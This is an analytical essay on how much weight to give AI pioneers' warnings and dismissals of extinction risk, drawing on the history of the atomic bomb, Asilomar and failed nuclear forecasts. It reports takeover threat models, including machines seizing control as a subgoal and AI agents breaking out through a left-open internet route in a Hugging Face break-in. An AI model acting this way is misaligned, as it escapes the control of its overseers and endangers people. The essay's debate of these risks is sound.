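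If each new generation of AI carried a 1% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one over fifty generations would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. LeCun would say that the chance per generation falls as engineers learn from smaller failures. That is true of faults that first appear in weaker systems, as many probably would, but not of a fault that appears only when a system is strong enough to resist correction. Engineers can also fly a new jet without passengers, but testing an AI safely depends on a sealed environment, and LeCun himself called OpenAI's leaky.

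### The missing design

LeCun also told TIME that engineers have not even begun to solve the safety problem, because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system. This resembles Littman's remark about airbags. Jordan goes further and rejects every step of the reasoning he attributes to Hinton. In Jordan's account, Hinton believes scientists have worked out how the brain operates and can reproduce it in silicon. They could then make any number of copies and combine what the copies learn, which would lead to exponential growth and superintelligence.

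Jordan's denial of feasibility seems too sweeping, since copying a program is easy. His doubts about whether anyone understands the brain are more reasonable, but superintelligence might not require that understanding, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

LeCun's remark about the missing design is a claim about what anyone can know, not a denial of feasibility or an assurance of safety. It conflicts with his own assurances, because if nobody can analyse the risk yet, nobody can call it extremely small. He could answer that his guardrail proposal is already an outline of a design and that he bases his confidence on it. But then critics can analyse it too. Byrnes has done so, and he expects it to produce human-level AI that pursues its own interests "with callous disregard for humanity".

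A physicist could have truthfully made the same remark about the atomic bomb in 1933. Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but knew of no element that would sustain one, and nobody could have calculated how much uranium a bomb needed or whether it would ignite the air. Frisch and Peierls produced the first realistic estimate for a uranium-235 bomb seven years later, and an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima five years after that. Without a design, physicists in 1933 had good reason to distrust detailed predictions, but not to expect that there would never be a bomb.

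The example does not prove that superintelligence is coming. In 1900 there was no design for Bolton's radium bicycle lamps either, and nobody ever needed a safety plan for them. The bomb was different because physicists already knew how much energy an atom contained, so they could see that releasing it quickly would be dangerous even without knowing how to do it. The equivalent argument for AI is that a system much cleverer than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, would be hard to stop. That argument doesn't need a blueprint, but it doesn't establish how likely such a system is.

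Byrnes imagines astronomers seeing a fleet of alien spaceships approaching the earth. He argues that nobody could calculate the probability that the aliens would wipe out humanity, yet everyone would agree that it was not negligible. The weakness of the example is that the astronomers can see the fleet. A reader of his essay objected similarly to the meteor analogy, saying that people would take a meteor seriously because several independent space agencies could publish their calculations. Forecasts about AI have no comparable support.

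Someone can reject LeCun's argument for waiting without accepting a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. But Byrnes, who put the chance of extinction from AI within fifty years above 10%, weakly opposed the ban on large training runs that people were proposing in 2023.

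### Why AI might differ in kind from the bomb

Wodecki (2024) reports in *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* that LeCun called the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons "ridiculous" at a conference in Cannes in February 2024. He argued that the bomb exists to destroy cities, while the purpose of AI is to add to human intelligence. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, added that a nuclear weapon is one application of a wider technology, while AI has many applications.

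A stronger version of this objection is that the two forecasts are of different kinds. Rutherford failed to foresee that a technology would succeed, whereas critics want LeCun to foresee that one will go disastrously wrong. A bomb destroys a city when it works as its designers intended, and once physicists understood fission, they could calculate the destruction in advance. An AI that turned on people would be malfunctioning, and its makers would have every reason to correct it. LeCun notes that developers can already adjust language models to keep them from giving dangerous answers. Rutherford's mistake is therefore weak evidence about how well LeCun will do.

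The objection works well against anyone who thinks AI is a kind of weapon, but less well against the argument about pioneers. Rutherford was talking about power from atoms, not weapons, and nuclear physics in 1933 had no destructive purpose. The fair comparison is between AI and nuclear physics as a whole, and Rossi's distinction between a technology and its applications supports it.

The point about known physics also counts against LeCun. Frisch and Peierls could calculate what a bomb would do because they knew the laws governing it. The makers of a neural network choose its structure and training, but the network learns most of its behaviour from examples, and Byrnes points out that large trained models are very difficult to inspect. As LeCun says, the makers can adjust these models, but they cannot predict the models' behaviour as the physicists predicted an explosion. In this respect,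 the difference between AI and the bomb makes an assurance about AI harder to justify.

Another reason LeCun thinks AI will not turn on people is that he sees no connection between being intelligent and wanting to dominate. He told TIME that evolution gave that desire to social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans are intelligent but lack it. In the conversation with Manyika, he compared future AI systems to a staff of research assistants who may be smarter than the scientist directing them, and said that "we will still be their boss".

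This is an assurance of safety. It addresses the idea that a clever machine would want power for its own sake, but not Hinton's worry about subgoals, in which a machine takes control only as a means to some harmless end. The comparison with orangutans is little help with that worry, since nobody gives orangutans ambitious tasks and the means to carry them out.

Competition also limits the makers' control. TechSpot reports that LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it". Fear of a German bomb led Frisch and Peierls to the opposite conclusion. Jordan hears the same reasoning in Silicon Valley, where people justify reckless experiments by saying that the Chinese must be doing them. He thinks they are wrong about China, but people can act on a mistaken fear of a rival as readily as on a justified one.

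### The harm that alarm does

LeCun and Jordan think that talk of extinction is hurting people now. LeCun told Axios that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will take their jobs and then cause human extinction. He told Forlini that such talk from the heads of AI companies is bad for the frightened public and is the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Jordan does not object to people discussing superintelligence as science fiction, but he thinks that when it dominates public debate, it becomes very harmful to young people and to the development of technology.

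Some of this harm is real. Forlini mentions a Financial Times report that staff at several AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could do serious harm. LeCun gives no figures for the students, and it would be hard to separate fear of extinction from fear of unemployment.

This argument is about the effects of speaking, not about feasibility or safety. A warning can be correct even if it frightens children. Whether it does more harm than good depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the warning reduces that likelihood. Byrnes objects that people who call the subject a distraction are assuming the risk is tiny, which is the point in dispute. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told the Cannes audience that discussing existential risk had also drawn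 attention to problems such as bias and breaches of privacy.

A scientist who believes that alarm makes teenagers ill has a good motive to sound calm in public even when he has private doubts, so his calm is weaker evidence that the danger is small. Nothing suggests that LeCun is hiding doubts. A scientist who believes that silence could kill everyone has an equally good motive to sound afraid.

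## The case for giving little weight to pioneers' warnings too

Hinton and LeCun both helped found deep learning. If that achievement does not qualify LeCun to call AI safe, it arguably does not qualify Hinton to say that AI may kill everyone. This symmetry objection also applies to employees of AI companies, since training models is no better preparation for judging the odds of human extinction. The objection became part of a public quarrel in September 2026, after a little-known researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic.

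### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, then 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. He also said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private.

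The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals people intend (alignment), replied that Coxon was correct. He estimated that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%, as quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", as quoted by the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Hinton told the BBC programme Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

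Senator Bernie Sanders told the same programme that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves talk like this. LeCun reasons similarly when he says that the people who design jet engines understand their safety best. Both men defer to people who build AI, but to different ones.

### What an insider can testify to

Ball attacked this deference in two essays. In the September essay, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face. Ball replies that he could have made up that story without inside knowledge. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10%, a number that Ball thinks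 has no basis. Ball also notes that Hinton, despite his Nobel Prize, makes claims about AI and consciousness that exasperate cognitive scientists.

Ball discounts optimists too. Demis Hassabis, another Nobel laureate and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, a claim that Ball says leaves drug developers staring into the distance. In his October essay, Ball blames the press for assuming that the makers of a technology know best. He argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the warnings add to it by implying that only a special genius could make something so dangerous.

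The CNN exchange supports a modest version of this. Coxon's public argument rested on an event that anyone could read about, so his former job adds nothing to it. But to show that insiders are *less* reliable than other people, as he claims, Ball would have to compare their forecasts with those of outsiders, and he gives only examples. His account of the break-in also gives unintended support to fears of losing control of AI. He cites Mitchell, LeCun's partner in the 2023 debate, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. Ball adds that the operators could have switched the system off at any time, "had they been paying attention", but people who fear losing control of AI expect inattention to be one of the causes.

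The fear that AI could take control is older than the AI industry, even if the industry has helped spread it. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that if intelligent machines were possible, people should at some stage expect them "to take control", according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*. Turing had no commercial reason to give this warning.

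Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, makes a narrower criticism that holds up better. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), posted two days after the resignation, he distinguishes what Coxon saw from what Coxon predicts. Three years inside two companies put Coxon in a good position to report what people there are thinking, and Hubinger's reply corroborated him. Marcus sees less reason to believe that these people understand how the world works outside their technical field. He expects machines to become superintelligent eventually, but he has never seen a careful explanation of how a superintelligent machine with a motive to take over would manage to kill every human. He thinks people who imagine such a war know nothing about how wars work.

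Marcus disputes the claim that AI will kill all humans, but he does not dismiss its dangers. In October he warned that people will die because of AI and said that leaving companies to police themselves is not enough, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

If Marcus is right about the testimony, it matters most for judging dismissals. If executives sound calm in public whether or not they are frightened, an outsider can learn very little from their calm, which is what the third step of the argument against dismissals requires. Coxon can be a good witness on that point even if he is a poor forecaster. But he is only one witness, and he was describing people at OpenAI and Anthropic, where LeCun has never worked.

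### What is left after discounting both sides

Suppose again that someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and that a pioneer is three times as likely to warn of danger when AI is dangerous as when it is safe. One warning raises the odds to 3 to 9, a chance of 25%, and a dismissal of equal strength brings the chance back to 10%. Warnings from Hinton and Bengio and a dismissal from LeCun would leave it at 25%, but only if Hinton and Bengio had reached their views independently. They have known each other for decades and have read the same arguments, so the second warning should count for less than the first.

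If the listener ignores all three men, the chance stays at 10%. The symmetry objection therefore removes a reason for alarm and a reason for calm, leaving the listener with whatever he believed on other grounds. It cannot show that extinction by AI is a fantasy, so Ball needs arguments about AI to establish that.

Warnings also assert less than dismissals. Hubinger's estimate allows for a chance of almost 90% that humanity survives the decade, whereas LeCun is not worried "at all". A scientist needs only one plausible route to disaster to say that it could happen, but has to rule out every route, including those nobody has thought of, to say that it will not. A warner can therefore know less than a dismisser and still be right. But saying that a disaster could happen conveys little, since a great many things could happen. Most of the information in Hubinger's warning is in his number, which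 he has not explained.

### Eminent people who predicted nuclear war

Ten days after Coxon resigned, the political scientist John Mueller turned the history of nuclear weapons against the people who warn about AI. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, lists confident predictions of catastrophe that did not come true. An earlier essay of his, Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, has more of them. Three are specific enough to check:

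- **1950:** The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that by the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", human life would have ended, or civilisation would have collapsed into barbarism, or a single world government would hold all the major weapons. UnHerd (2021) gives the date of the essay as 1950, and Mueller puts it a year later.
- **1960:** The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, by Mueller's account, called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years.
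- **1979:** Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, declared that "the world is moving ineluctably towards a third world war". He did not believe that anything could be done to prevent it.

All three were wrong, and their confidence makes the errors worse. Snow had said in a 1959 lecture that scientists have "the future in their bones" (*Out of the Nuclear Shadow*, 2015).

Other items on Mueller's lists are weaker. Jonathan Schell's bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) told readers they would soon have to choose between extinction and getting rid of nuclear weapons, which is closer to an appeal than a forecast. The strategist Herman Kahn thought an uncontrolled arms race could hardly go on for decades without disaster. Governments later agreed to limit tests and arsenals, so nobody can say whether he was right.

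Some people on the other side of the AI debate accept part of Mueller's case. lukeprog (2019), who was reading nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, agrees in *Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)* that nuclear weapons have mattered less, and spread to fewer countries, than most people in the 1940s expected.

The list does little to discredit Hinton, however, because none of the three men on it founded nuclear physics. Russell was a philosopher, Morgenthau studied politics, and Snow had trained as a chemist before he turned to novels. Their failures are enough to answer Sanders, because they show that eminent people can be badly wrong about the end of the world, but they are not evidence about pioneers. All three were also forecasting what governments would do with weapons that already existed. Coxon's fear of a race between companies is a similar forecast, so the nuclear record should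 make him less sure of it. Hinton's worry about subgoals is a claim about how a machine would behave, and the conduct of governments in the Cold War has little bearing on it.

Mueller chose his cases because they failed, so his list has the same selection bias as a list of mistaken dismissals. The list omits Frisch and Peierls, whose 1940 warning was correct.

Writers who make the same argument disagree about its main example, nuclear war. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts it first in a series of false alarms that also includes overpopulation and resource exhaustion. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* has a similar list, including peak oil and the population bomb, but treats global nuclear war as the one danger that was existential. If CSIS is right, the people who warned about the bomb were warning of a real danger.

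### What the atomic scientists warned of in 1945

Some pioneers of nuclear physics gave warnings in 1945 that accounts of their complacency leave out. In June, a committee at the Chicago laboratory where Fermi had built his reactor sent the American government the Franck Report, named after its chairman, the Nobel laureate James Franck. The committee argued that secrecy would not protect the American lead, because Soviet physicists could retrace the work within a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. It recommended first showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place. In July, Szilard drafted a petition to President Truman, which about seventy scientists signed. They asked him not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless Japan had refused to surrender on published terms, and they feared that the country that used the bomb first might open an era of devastation.

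Events have since tested part of what these pioneers and their close colleagues said. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, American estimates of when it would do so had ranged from two years to twenty to never, and the news shocked nearly everyone. The Franck committee's "few years" was better than most estimates, and the arms race followed as the committee had expected, but the era of devastation has not come.

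So the scientists did well at predicting what other physicists could build. By 1945 they knew how to make a bomb and roughly how hard it was, which Rutherford could not have known in 1933. They had no such advantage in predicting what governments would do with their arsenals. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb and on early computers, wrote in 1955 that the globe was in "a rapidly maturing crisis", in an essay reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018). That warning is hard to count as a success or a failure because it has no date or definite outcome.

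Many of these scientists spoke out from a sense of duty. The chemist Linus Pauling, who campaigned against the bomb, argued that scientists had "a special responsibility" because almost every public issue has some scientific aspect. That may be a good reason to speak, but it also leads scientists into subjects where they know no more than anyone else, which is Marcus's complaint about AI researchers.

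### Biologists who warned about their own work

The best case for discounting a pioneer's warning comes from biology. AI Impacts recounts that in 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to bacterial DNA. Berg planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared the altered bacteria might escape the laboratory and persuaded him to stop. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Berg, asked for a moratorium on certain experiments of this kind. Biologists disagreed about whether it was necessary but kept to it.

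The following year, scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California, with invited journalists present. They decided that most of the research could go ahead under strict guidelines, but that experiments with highly dangerous organisms or toxic genes should not be done. The National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of funding. Over the next decades the work proved mostly safe, and many of the rules were relaxed.

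Berg, a pioneer who had warned about his own field, said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks", but that they had no data to go on and it had been sensible to be prudent. In 2015 he gave a slightly different account, saying that the committee's members had really believed there was probably little or no risk, but that nobody could say the risk was zero.

Together, the two remarks suggest that the biologists acted in public as if the danger were greater than most of them believed. Coxon describes the reverse, people who are more frightened in private than they admit. An outsider who infers a scientist's real estimate of the danger from his public conduct could therefore guess too high or too low.

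Berg's defence of the moratorium does not depend on whether he was right about the risk. The biologists lost some time and some experiments, and they could start again whenever they liked. Whether a warning deserves action depends partly on the warner's reliability, what would be lost by acting, and what happens if the warning is ignored. A long ban on more capable AI would mean a far greater loss than the 1974 pause did, so Asilomar supports small, reversible precautions better than it supports large ones.

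### Disasters that did not happen

People who worried about nuclear war can reply to Mueller that the absence of a war does not show that the risk was low. They are partly right. About 77 years have passed since the first Soviet test. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10% each year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 1 in 3,300, so the average risk was almost certainly lower than that. But the chance would have been 46% at a yearly risk of 1%, and 93% at 0.1%. Peace was therefore only about twice as likely at the lower of these two risks as at the higher. The record is enough to reject Snow's certainty, but it is weak evidence on whether the risk was worrying or small.

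Defenders of the higher figure point to close calls, especially the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In an exchange with the journalist John Horgan, published by Scientific American as *The Risks of Nuclear Weapons*, Mueller replies that the number of weapons that existed at the time proves nothing unless someone can show that they were going to be used. He is right about the number, but a risk can be serious even if no one can show that disaster was about to happen.

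Lists of failed apocalypses have a further limitation, because if a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to add it. Survivors will always find that such predictions have failed, however large the risk was. The failed predictions of Snow and Morgenthau still count against them, because people could have survived the events they predicted and recorded them.

The same problem affects Mueller's joke about AI. He says that if humanity is still here in ten years, the alarmists will be able to boast that they were "90 percent right". Survival would be some evidence against Hubinger, but very little. He gives survival a probability of at most 90%, while someone who puts the risk at 0.1% gives it 99.9%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. A forecaster who names intermediate steps is easier to prove wrong. In one version of *AI 2027*, a scenario Pinker (2026) criticizes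 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, but readers can check the earlier stages long before then.

Another reply is that warnings can prevent what they predict. Mueller himself gives this some support by quoting with approval a New York Times editorial, which argues that human society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". People seldom decide to restrain something that nobody has warned them about. But this reply makes a warning impossible to refute, because the warner can always say that disaster was avoided because people listened. The blog Sociological Eye (2020) doubts that many predictions undermine themselves in this way, because so many events, including the American Civil War, have happened despite strenuous warnings.

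One way to test whether precautions prevented a disaster is to relax them and see whether harm follows. Biologists gradually relaxed the precautions agreed at Asilomar, the research stayed mostly safe, and Berg could conclude that the danger had been smaller than he feared. No government has run the equivalent test with nuclear weapons, and trying it would be reckless. In any case, the argument that precautions prevented disaster can't defend Morgenthau's warning, because he said that prevention was impossible.

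### What a warning costs the speaker

A scientist who warns against his own field may lose money, friends or a career, and people seldom accept such losses to say something they do not believe. According to Stanciuc, Coxon left the AI industry altogether while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Marcus reports that strangers then spread lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and accused him, without real evidence, of being a political operative. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

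Critics answer that alarm about AI attracts investment in it. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Marcus goes further and writes that every time people "scream that AI is going to kill us all", venture capitalists put in billions more.

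Neither shows that the warnings attracted the investment. Investment grew while the products improved and gained hundreds of millions of users, which would attract investors by itself. Investors have also put large sums into Nvidia, although Huang rejects the warnings. LeCun, who disagrees with the alarmists, thinks their talk is the worst marketing campaign imaginable. In September 2026, Sanders responded to Coxon's posts by promising a bill to pause AI development, which counts against the claim about regulation.

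Even if alarm attracts investment, the money goes to companies, and the people who warn have different ties to them. Amodei still runs Anthropic and means to keep building, so he risked little by agreeing with Coxon and may have made his product look powerful. Hubinger still works there, but he told the public that his employer has no plan for its central safety problem, which is unlikely to attract buyers before a share sale. Coxon gains nothing from his former employers' growth unless he kept shares in them, though he did gain an audience, and some people would give up a good job for that.

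On balance, the cost argument works for Coxon, less well for Hubinger and hardly at all for Amodei. In each case it supports only the speaker's sincerity, which Ball never denied, and Snow and Morgenthau were presumably sincere too.

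## Whether Rutherford and Fermi were wrong, and what a few failures can prove

Writers who distrust pioneers' dismissals nearly always cite the same two physicists. Rutherford called atomic power moonshine in 1933, and Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility in 1939. But both men said something narrower than the usual quotations suggest, and even two clear errors would not show how often pioneers are wrong when they dismiss a possibility in their field.

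### What Rutherford said at Leicester

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford spoke in Leicester at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, where the press got much of its science news. He discussed transmutation, the changing of one element into another, and Nature (1933) called the talk a masterly review of 25 years' work. The newest method came from his own laboratory in Cambridge, where John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built a machine that fired protons (hydrogen nuclei) at lithium. When a proton entered a lithium nucleus, the nucleus split into two alpha particles (helium nuclei).

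Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the proton carried. (An electronvolt is a unit for the energy of single particles, and even a vigorous chemical reaction yields only a few.) One newspaper predicted the abolition of "irksome manual labour". But nearly all the protons missed. A nucleus is a tiny target, it repels protons because both carry a positive charge, and a proton that misses soon loses its energy to the electrons around it. Badash and colleagues put the success rate at one proton in a hundred million. With protons of a million electronvolts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as the reactions released. To break even, one proton in 17 would have had to succeed. The reaction also could not sustain itself, because the alpha particles it produced were charged too and seldom reached another nucleus.

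Reports of Rutherford's conclusion differ. In the text from The Times that a physics blog reprinted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he granted that a single proton might release much more energy than it supplied, but said that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way" and that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Today in Science History credits The Times with slightly different words, in which the energy is "a very poor kind of thing". Nature shortened the warning to one sentence about "the merest moonshine". In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, the warning is limited to anyone who claims to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In the 1939 biography by his colleague Arthur Eve, however, Rutherford says he believes people are unlikely ever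 to control atomic energy to a commercially valuable extent.

Readers far from Leicester did not see Rutherford's conditions. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) carried a cable under the words "A theory exploded", which reported that experiments had proved the hope of releasing nature's energy to be moonshine. The cable also reported that the atom had split into at least 80 constituents, probably a garbled reference to the eighty-odd known elements.

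Rutherford was right that firing protons at lithium would not become a practical source of power. He was also right given what was known in 1933, since fission was not discovered until five years later. If he said "not likely ever", he was wrong within a decade. Several American scientists endorsed his view in the newspapers, including Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University. H. H. Sheldon of New York University saw its weakness at once and refused to believe that scientists had finished discovering new fundamental principles.

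Rutherford is a better match for LeCun than he first appears, because his firmest claim was about the method then in use, just as LeCun's is about language models. Rutherford was right about that method, but a different one worked nine years later.

### What Szilard thought of, and when

Leo Szilard, who had fled Berlin that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. According to his *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), he thought about it as he walked through the city, and an idea came to him as he crossed a street when the traffic light changed. If some element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. Rutherford's arithmetic did not apply to such a process, because neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them and nobody has to accelerate them, and because each reaction would supply the particles for the next.

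Szilard had reasons to look for an answer. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* adds that he tended to take confident denials as a challenge, and that he had been thinking about atomic energy as a way to travel into space.

Ord writes in *The Precipice* that Szilard had the idea "the very next morning" after the speech. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, points out that Ord concedes in a footnote that there is some debate over the timing and over how much of the puzzle Szilard had solved. Szilard gave no date, and he could not remember whether the meeting had been in August, September or October. Badash and colleagues give a sequence of events that makes the next morning unlikely. In their account, Szilard first went to Cambridge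 and proposed to Rutherford a chain of charged particles, in which alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford knew how rarely such particles hit anything, and Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out of the office. The rebuff may have led Szilard to consider neutrons.

In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller recalled Rutherford spending 20 minutes or more of a lecture on the folly of people who believed in nuclear energy. Teller could not say whether he had heard the lecture before or after a conversation with Szilard.

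Szilard's solution was also far from complete. He did not know which element would work. He suspected beryllium, partly because physicists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium. His 1934 patent application describes chain reactions that depend on double neutrons, particles that nobody had shown to exist, and names no fuel that would have worked. He wanted to test all 92 elements, which would have led him to uranium, but he could not raise the £2,000 he needed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England.

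In December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent in secret, and asked it to withdraw the application because he could not make the process work. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence of fission, and in January Szilard sent a telegram to cancel his letter.

Szilard therefore gets too much credit in the popular story of a blind expert and a clear-sighted outsider, because neither he nor Rutherford knew a route to atomic energy in 1933. But the same facts support Yudkowsky's claim that researchers cannot feel a breakthrough coming. Szilard, the most determined believer in the chain reaction, gave up on it in the same month as the discovery that made it possible.

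### Whether Rutherford was hiding what he foresaw

The historian of science John Jenkin thinks Rutherford was not mistaken. In a 2011 paper, which *Advent calendar #23* quotes, Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the atom's energy, and that his later denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a new weapon and a dreadful war.

Rutherford had thought about the danger. In 1903 he playfully suggested to a colleague that a suitable detonator might start a wave of disintegration through all matter and turn the globe into helium. At a public meeting in 1916, during the First World War, he said he hoped nobody would learn to release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also mentions this fear. Around 1930, at a Royal Society party, he sought out Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial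 Defence, and told him that nuclear experiments might some day matter to the country's defence.

Other evidence fits badly with a policy of concealment. Rutherford told an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, not to be alarmed, because if atomic disintegration had been feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". He had little reason to deceive a friend in private. He also drew public attention to neutrons, which someone trying to hide the route to a bomb would hardly have done. Nature's report of the Leicester talk calls the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research", and in a public lecture in January 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if only someone could produce them cheaply.

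Szilard later pressed Rutherford about the danger of people misusing chain reactions, and Badash and colleagues find no evidence that Szilard convinced him. If Rutherford had shared the fear, he would have had an ally in Szilard. Badash and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the moonshine remark, that wild speculation in the newspapers irritated him. This accounts for everything Jenkin's explanation does except the approach to Hankey, which is weak evidence because it was only a passing thought at a party.

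If Jenkin is right, the episode is not an example of poor foresight. Ord replies that the public would still have been wrong to trust what the leading authority told it. Aird accepts this only for cases when an expert might plausibly want to keep attention away from a danger. That limit is sensible, but an outsider often cannot tell whether an expert has such a motive. An expert who does will deny the danger whether or not it is real, so his denial is not evidence either way.

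### Fermi's ten percent

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard feared that Germany would build a bomb, and he wanted physicists to keep their results secret. He asked Rabi to speak to Fermi. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!", and Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that splitting uranium would release neutrons, which could then lead to a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said that if a doctor told him he had a remote chance of dying of pneumonia, and it was ten per cent, he would get excited about it.

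All of this comes from Szilard, who told the story about two decades later. It is unclear whether Fermi's figure covered the release of neutrons or the whole chain reaction, and it was not a forecast that anyone would build a bomb. The usual retelling also leaves out that Rabi was one of the scientists who had agreed with Rutherford in 1933.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, thinks Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was a mistake. As far as he knows, nobody had a physical reason to consider a chain reaction improbable. No one had demonstrated one by early 1939, but no one would have done so by then even if it was possible. Chain reactions could have been impossible only because of some fact about physics that nobody yet knew. He suspects that Fermi was playing the part of the solemn doubter and would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's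 reply. Yudkowsky admits that this may be unkind to a man famous for his estimates.

Yudkowsky is right that the lack of a demonstration was poor evidence against the chain reaction. But physicists did have a reason for doubt. Nobody had yet measured whether fission released any neutrons, let alone enough to sustain a chain reaction. Otto Frisch, who had just confirmed fission by experiment, concluded from the existence of uranium deposits that there could not be enough. Rutherford had used the same argument to comfort Smithells. Frisch was at least giving a reason and not inventing a number, but the argument was faulty because natural deposits are poor evidence about uranium that physicists have purified and arranged to sustain a reaction. *Scientific American* generalised too far in the same way in 1940.

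Fermi acted as if a ten per cent chance was worth investigating. He had already thought of the chain reaction himself, and he set up an experiment to look for the neutrons. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn saw them in a single afternoon, using a gram of rented radium. Fermi's apparatus did not work well at first, but it also detected the neutrons once he borrowed Szilard and Zinn's neutron source. He and Szilard then studied whether uranium and water could sustain a reaction.

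Fermi and Szilard differed over precautions. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and acting on it. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication, but insisted on publishing when he learned that Joliot's team in Paris had done so.

### Whether a forecast of ten percent can be wrong

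Aird suggests that Fermi may have made little or no error. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of many events, about one in ten of them should happen, and the chain reaction may have been one of those. Nobody can tell from a single case whether Fermi was well calibrated.

The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Fermi's 10% scores (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But suppose Fermi had given 10% to ten similar possibilities and only this one had come true. His total would be 0.90, compared with 2.5 for someone who said 50% every time and 0.98 for someone who said 1% every time. He would be the best forecaster of the three, even though he would rank behind the person who said 50% if they were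 judged only on the event that happened.

The outcome is still some evidence against Fermi, because someone who said 50% gave it five times the probability he did. Aird says a stronger conclusion would require a wide and unbiased selection of Fermi's other predictions. Nobody in this dispute has produced one.

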